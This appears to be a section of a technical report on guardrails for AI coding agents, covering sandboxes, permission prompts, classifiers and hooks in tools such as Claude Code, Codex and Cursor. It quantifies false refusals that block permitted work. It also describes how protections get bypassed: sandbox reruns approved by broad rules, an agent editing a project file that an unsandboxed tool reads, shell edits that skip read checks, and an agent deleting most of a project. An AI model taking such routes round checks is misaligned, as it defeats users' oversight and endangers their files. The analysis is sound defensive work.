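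No single action meets all the guardrails listed in the columns, so a product can look well protected across its row and still be weak on one route. Gemini CLI, for example, denies its file tools access outside the project, but without the optional sandbox, a shell command can change files there if it gets past the filter and any prompt. Cursor's sandbox limits shell commands, but its file tools can write outside the project, subject only to a blocklist that Zhong and colleagues describe as best-effort.

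The 147 collected reports contain some evidence that guardrails fail in combination. They describe 77 failures through the shell, 52 effect-blind filters and 41 sandboxes that fitted the work badly. That makes 170 failures, so at least 12 reports must include more than one kind. The counts don't show whether the failures in those reports involved the same action.

### Layers that someone can waive

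A sandbox that offers to rerun a failed command outside it is a waivable layer, meaning that someone or something can override its refusals. If a check misses a share *m* of harmful actions and a share *w* of its correct refusals is later waived, its real miss rate is *m* + *w*(1 − *m*). With the illustrative miss rate of 20% and half of the correct refusals waived, the real miss rate is 60%. Two such checks with independent errors, only one of them waivable, would let through 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of harmful actions. Two checks that can't be waived would let through the same share if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

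In Claude Code, who can waive the sandbox depends on the mode and the rules:

| Situation in a terminal session | Who decides on the rerun |
|---|---|
| Manual mode, no matching allow rule | The user |
| Auto mode, no matching allow rule | The classifier |
| Manual or auto mode, matching allow rule | Nobody: the command runs |
| Mode that skips prompts | Nobody: the command runs |
| Mode that denies whatever would prompt | Nobody: Claude Code refuses |

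In Manual mode, the matching allow rule, `Bash(npm run *)`, stays in force. Surprisingly, it would approve both the cleaning script's first run and its rerun outside the sandbox, so the script would delete the shared images without a prompt. A user who saved that rule to avoid prompts about builds probably didn't mean to exempt them from the sandbox.

Claude Code has two remedies. Strict sandbox mode disables the rerun. A milder option is an ask rule for the rerun request, which makes Claude Code prompt the user, even in auto mode, and takes precedence over a matching allow rule. The user can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox, even in strict mode. If that list includes a tool that takes its instructions from a project file, the agent can edit the file and then run the tool with the user's full access.

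When the main agent asks to leave the sandbox, Codex can send the request to a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI explains that pressure to finish the task pushes the main agent to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome", while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. If the review fails or times out, Codex doesn't run the action.

The division of roles is sensible, but few actions have to pass both the reviewer and the sandbox. OpenAI states that the reviewer doesn't examine routine actions that the sandbox already allows, so a deletion inside the project runs without review. The reviewer does check commands that would leave the sandbox, but those it approves run without the limits they were allowed to bypass.

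Some settings waive several layers at once, even though the layers may otherwise be independent. One Codex option turns off the sandbox and all approval prompts. Claude Code's mode that skips prompts leaves deny rules and hooks in force, but it approves reruns outside the sandbox and, by default, lets sandboxed commands contact any host the user hasn't explicitly denied.

An agent that could edit the harness's settings might remove a layer that no person had decided to remove. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to the files that hold its permissions and hooks, even inside the project folder. Public reports describe agents that changed an editor's security settings because they could write anywhere in the project.

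A layer can also be missing because of a mistake. For example, a wrong path in a hook's configuration keeps the script from starting. On Windows, Claude Code may run commands through PowerShell, and a hook that matches only the Bash tool won't run for those commands. Testing a protective hook with an action it should block is a good way to catch such mistakes.

Most waivers begin when a check blocks legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and GPU access. They report that repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it entirely. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

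## False refusals and their consequences

The Cursor user who turned off delete protection wanted the agent to delete some files, and the protection prevented it. Unlike a false refusal, a justified refusal blocks an action the user would not have wanted. A needless prompt takes the user's attention, but the work continues once the user approves the action.

| What the harness does | The user would have wanted the action | The user would not have wanted it |
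|---|---|---|
| Runs it | Correct | Miss |
| Asks the user | Needless prompt | Useful prompt |
| Blocks it | False refusal | Justified refusal |

The columns depend on whether the user would have allowed the action if they had fully understood its effect. Nobody records that hypothetical decision, so researchers use substitutes, such as whether a user approved the action at the time. The columns also classify the action regardless of its goal. If a user asks an agent to clean up old branches and it tries to delete a colleague's branch, refusing the deletion is justified even though the cleanup was legitimate.

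### When nobody answers a prompt

A needless permission prompt becomes a false refusal if the user is away and the harness treats the lack of an answer as a denial. When a script starts Claude Code with no user present, the session now begins in Manual mode unless the script selects another. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then denies every call that needs approval, unless something such as an allow rule or a hook approves it. In the mode that denies whatever would prompt, an ask rule works as a deny rule. Claude Code also denies the tool for asking the user questions, so the model can't ask what the user meant.

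In terminal sessions, a prompt from an ask rule stays open until somebody answers, but a prompt for deleting a critical folder expires after two minutes. After three of these prompts have expired, Claude Code immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

If the classifier on Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action, however harmless, just as it would if the user didn't respond. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can stop the agent's turn.

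*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 had to leave it. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the 720. If nobody had answered the prompts, all 720, about 7% of the total, would have failed or waited, including the 713 that a separate reviewing agent approved.

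### False refusals by the read-before-edit rule

Formatters, which tidy the layout of code, are a common source of false refusals under a strict version check. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* points out that a formatter can rewrite a file between the agent's read and its edit. If a formatter runs after every edit, the version the harness has just stored is immediately out of date, so an agent making ten edits to one file would need up to nine extra reads.

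Checking the current content avoids such a refusal if the formatter left the quoted text unchanged. But if the configuration file in the earlier example originally contained `port=8080` and the formatter added the spaces, the model's quotation no longer matches, and the model has to read the file again. The harness can't avoid this second read without guessing which text the model meant.

Some refusals occur when the file has not changed. Windows users of an earlier version of Claude Code reported the error "File has been unexpectedly modified" on files they believed nobody had touched. The blog post *Fix* recommends telling the agent to use complete Windows paths, with drive letters and backslashes, for every file operation, but other users recommended relative paths. The contradictory advice suggests that people were working around the error without knowing its cause. A content check would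 help whatever the cause, because the old text still matches if the file is unchanged.

A harness can also fail to count a read. *read before write rules are broken* (2026), a bug report for the tool RTK, describes agents that read a file through RTK instead of the harness's own read tool. The next edit failed in Claude Code and OpenCode, and the agent had to read the file again. The refusal may be justified if RTK's output, which the report calls optimised content, leaves anything out, because the model then hasn't received the whole file. Claude Code's exemption for newer models avoids the second read in most cases, but it carries the risks of skipping reads.

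Code in the harness can exempt new files by checking whether the path exists, but a written instruction such as "always read a file before you write to it" has no such check. An agent that follows it literally tries to read a file that doesn't exist, gets an error, and may conclude that it can't proceed. Pull request 2488 in the aidevops project concerns a written rule that was wrongly applied to new files.

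### False refusals by filters and hooks

Claude Code prompts for approval when it can't parse a command. This is a sensible default when a user is present, but when no one is there to approve the command, the prompt is effectively a refusal, even if the command is harmless.

Claude Code has a special check for commands that would delete a critical folder, but it may also flag commands that delete nothing. According to Anthropic, a command without `rm` can trigger the check because the shell may parse the text differently than Claude Code did, and the part Claude Code didn't check could contain a deletion. No allow rule can approve such a command. Anthropic advises the user to read the command and then either approve the prompt or, after a denial, run it by hand.

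Other harmless commands parse correctly, but no rule fits them. A developer may routinely delete temporary files with `find` and a pattern such as `*.tmp`. Anthropic states that an allow rule can't approve this command, because Claude Code would treat the asterisk as a wildcard in the rule. In Manual mode, the user has to approve the command every time or write a hook for it.

Deny rules can block more than the user intended. On Windows with Git Bash installed, a rule that denies only `git push` in Bash also turns off the separate PowerShell tool for the whole session, without a warning. Anthropic does this because Bash rules don't restrict PowerShell, so the agent could otherwise run the denied command there. The agent can usually continue in Bash, but it can't do work that depends on PowerShell, even if that work has nothing to do with `git push`. The user can turn PowerShell back on once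 they work out why it is missing.

A hook makes the same kind of error when its test is too simple to capture what the user wants. The YUL hook blocks outdated package versions, but Sharma and colleagues found that agents sometimes declare an older version on purpose because of a compatibility constraint. If the project needs the older version, blocking it is a false refusal, even though the hook's registry lookup was correct.

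### False refusals by sandboxes

Zhong and colleagues collected 41 reports of badly fitting sandboxes, including some that blocked test suites, builds and access to the graphics processor. A program that needs the graphics processor fails if the sandbox doesn't expose it, even when using it would put no files at risk.

The 41 cases also include sandboxes that were too permissive, where agents deleted writable project files or leaked credentials they were allowed to read, so the number isn't a count of false refusals. The collection consists of reports about the misuse of files, and a developer whose tests merely fail in a sandbox has little reason to file one. The number therefore doesn't measure how often sandboxes block legitimate work.

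### How many blocks are justified?

Even a check that rarely errs can produce mostly false refusals, because harmful calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 imply that auto mode's classifier catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would block 83 harmful calls and about 400 harmless ones, so about 17% of its blocks would be justified.

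In general, let *h* be the share of calls that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the classifier detects, and *f* its rate of false refusals. The share of blocks that are justified is:

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The 100 harmful calls are an assumption, since nobody has published the real share. It makes a great difference:

| Harmful calls in 100,000 (assumed) | Justified refusals | False refusals | Share of blocks that are justified |
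|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 360 | 96% |

Half of the blocks are justified when roughly one call in 210 is harmful. The share of justified blocks depends much less on the detection rate than on how common harmful calls are. With 100 harmful calls, raising the detection rate from 70% to 91%, its whole plausible range, increases that share only from about 15% to 18%.

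A check whose blocks are usually wrong can still be worth having. In the example with 100 harmful calls, the user gets about five false refusals for each harmful call stopped. According to Anthropic, the agent has to retry once after a false refusal and usually finds another way. Five retries are little trouble to protect a database, but a lot to protect a scratch file. The classifier's fast first stage alone would have been a much worse tradeoff, catching about 93 of the 100 harmful calls instead of 83 but producing roughly 8,500 false refusals instead of 400.

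The 400 would also be spread unevenly across users. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. A company with unusual internal servers could receive many false refusals for the same routine action, while most users receive almost none.

The share of justified blocks can also make a classifier look better than it is. In the outside test that Machine Heart summarised, auto mode blocked 49 of 253 actions, and 27 of those blocks (55%) were justified, compared with 17% in the example. But the test used deliberately ambiguous requests, and 56% of the actions that auto mode allowed were also unauthorised. The classifier blocked unauthorised and authorised actions at nearly the same rate (19.0% and 19.8%), so a block did not indicate that an action was unauthorised.

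The number of blocks doesn't show how well a guardrail works, though companies sometimes treat it as evidence of quality. About 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial by the classifier, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But false refusals alone could produce that figure. If errors are independent, a false refusal rate of 0.4% per call gives a session of 26 harmless calls a 10% chance of at least one denial. Someone would have to examine the denials to find out how many were justified.

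OpenAI's numbers also don't show how many denials were false refusals. The reviewing agent denied 7 of the 720 actions in the snapshot, or 1.0%. In a separate sample of actions that users had approved, it would have denied 0.9%. If those approvals were sound, most of the seven denials could have been false refusals. But users approve many actions without reading them, so the reviewer may have been right in some of the disagreements.

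### How agents respond

The most ordinary consequence of a false refusal is a wasted turn. The 112 routine file tasks in the YoloFS experiment give an idea of how much is wasted, because the user had asked for each one. Zhong and colleagues report the results by file location. Some files were behind a link, an entry in the project folder that leads elsewhere.

| | Inside the project | Outside it | Behind a link |
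|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tasks completed | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Claude Code, tool calls per task | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Codex, tasks completed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Codex, tool calls per task | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini CLI, tasks completed | 92% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini CLI, tool calls per task | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Codex completed every task but often ran a command twice, first inside the sandbox, where it failed, and then outside it with the user's permission. Gemini CLI's failures mostly came from a built-in policy against paths outside the project. It kept trying, which is why it averaged 5.7 calls on tasks that needed one.

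Refusals cause the least disruption when the model changes its request, but models don't always do so. Some agents have ignored the instruction in the error message to reread the file and repeated the same refused edit many times. Harnesses therefore limit repeated refusals. Claude Code brings the user back in when its limits are reached. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row or ten within a recent window, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. These limits are meant for an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful, but a few false refusals in a row also trigger them.

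When the model changes its request after a refusal, it may reach the same end by another permitted route. The user would want this if the refusal was false, but if it was justified, the model has bypassed the guardrail. The model often can't tell which kind of refusal it received, because both appear as a denied call.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the reviewer's denials. In the snapshot, it took a safer path in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. This is encouraging, but seven cases is a small sample and the figures come from OpenAI's own staff. They also don't show whether the original action was harmful, because an agent can find an alternative after a false refusal too.

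When an agent's first approach fails, it may also try a worse one. Anthropic describes an internal session in which an upload to a company drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which the classifier blocked. The upload failure wasn't a refusal by a check, but a false refusal can have the same effect. Someone who adds a restriction should therefore consider what the agent is likely to try next. For example, if a harness wrongly refuses an edit, the agent may make the same change through the shell, which skips the read check and usually leaves no way to undo the change.

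### How users respond

A person who is tired of refusals can remove the check, which the agent normally can't do. In the clearest example from Zhong and colleagues' collection, a Cursor user disabled delete protection to clean up duplicate files and later lost 90% of the project.

The protection had blocked a kind of action that the user legitimately wanted. The task only required permission to delete certain duplicates, but the user switched the protection off for every file, and it apparently stayed off after the cleanup. The published summary doesn't describe how the agent carried out the later deletion, so the protection might not have blocked it anyway. Still, switching it off left the project with one fewer check when something went wrong.

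In the base-rate example, a user who turns the classifier off for the next 100,000 calls avoids about 400 false refusals but lets 83 more harmful calls run. The user experiences each false refusal but seldom learns about the harm that a check prevented, so turning the classifier off can seem reasonable until the first serious loss.

The 80 reports involving automatic approval are weaker evidence about false refusals, because those users would have approved many of the prompts they skipped. The reports do show that some people stop using a check altogether when they find it too burdensome.

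Many others weaken the check instead. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written their own allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed script interpreters so broadly that the effect is much the same. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI let Codex run anything that begins with `python` outside the sandbox. One person had permanently allowed a command that starts a second Codex session with its protections off.

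There is some evidence that people keep a check enabled if it interrupts them less. Within OpenAI, most tokens used in the Codex desktop app now come from the mode with the reviewing agent, and that share is rising. Trębacz and colleagues don't report which mode those users switched from. The reviewer is an improvement for someone who had no checks before, but a careful user who used to read every prompt may have lost some protection.

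### Refusal messages

A good refusal message gives the reason and names a permitted next step. The best evidence for this comes from the YUL hook, whose message contains the exact version to use. Sharma and colleagues report that 52 of 54 outdated runs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ended on the latest release, about the same share as with Claude Opus 5.5. The two models come from different companies and ran in different harnesses, so the effect isn't limited to one product. But the experiment didn't test a hook that blocked without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the success came from the message.

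*write_guard*, the documentation for an optional check in a small agent project, provides a rough comparison. The project has one tool for creating files and another for editing them, and agents chose the wrong one about 57% of the time on its programming benchmark. With the check on, the refusal names the correct tool, and the agent recovers in one exchange instead of three. The project reports these figures itself and gives no details of the test, but saving exchanges this way is plausible because the correction is so simple.

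The best refusal messages describe a change that removes the danger. By default, auto mode's classifier blocks a forced deletion when the folder's name is in a variable whose value it can't determine. According to Anthropic, the block clears when the agent writes the actual path into the command, so the classifier can evaluate what the command would delete. If a user has turned on Claude Code's support for the version control system Perforce, the edit tool blocks changes to read-only files and returns an instruction for the model to check the file out first.

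Some refusal messages help the agent continue but lead it to bypass a protection. For example, the refusal for older text encodings can lead the agent to use the shell, where the read-before-edit rule doesn't apply.

When the action itself is unacceptable, the message has to discourage the agent from trying to get the same result another way. When the reviewing agent denies an action, OpenAI returns the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The coding agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it has to stop and ask the user. When Claude Code's classifier returns only the name of a rule, the coding agent learns the kind of suspected danger but may have to guess which part of the command caused the block.

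Users can write refusal messages too. If a Claude Code user declines a permission prompt and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops the turn if the user declines a prompt from the main conversation without a comment. A short comment such as "keep the tests folder" is therefore often worth typing.

### Narrower rules and later prompts

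Narrower rules would have suited the Cursor user, who needed an exception for one set of files. They also reduce needless prompts if they permit exactly the harmless commands a project uses. To help users write them, Anthropic added a feature to Claude Code that scans past sessions for common read-only calls and proposes an allowlist. This list is a better starting point than allowing a whole interpreter after repeated prompts.

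Narrower rules are a sound idea, but direct evidence for them is missing. Anthropic's description of the feature gives no figures for how many prompts it removes, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a trial in which narrower rules reduced false refusals or kept users from disabling a check. Narrow rules also take work to maintain, since each new tool or folder may need another rule.

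Requesting permission at the moment of access, as YoloFS does, avoids some of that work because nobody has to predict what a command will need. On the 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed 1.1 tool calls per task, compared with 1.8 for Codex, which requests permission only after the sandbox has blocked a command.

The list of refused accesses that YoloFS gives the agent can also save work. A blocked read often appears in a program's output as an obscure error, and the agent may start trying to fix code that works. The list lets the agent trace the error to a denied permission. Zhong and colleagues describe this benefit but do not measure it separately.

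All of these results depend on someone answering the access requests. In the experiment, an automated user approved each request immediately. A build that needs an unforeseen file while the user is asleep still fails. For unattended work, the user has to approve likely accesses in advance or let a classifier decide, and either choice brings back errors that a prompt at the moment of access was meant to avoid.
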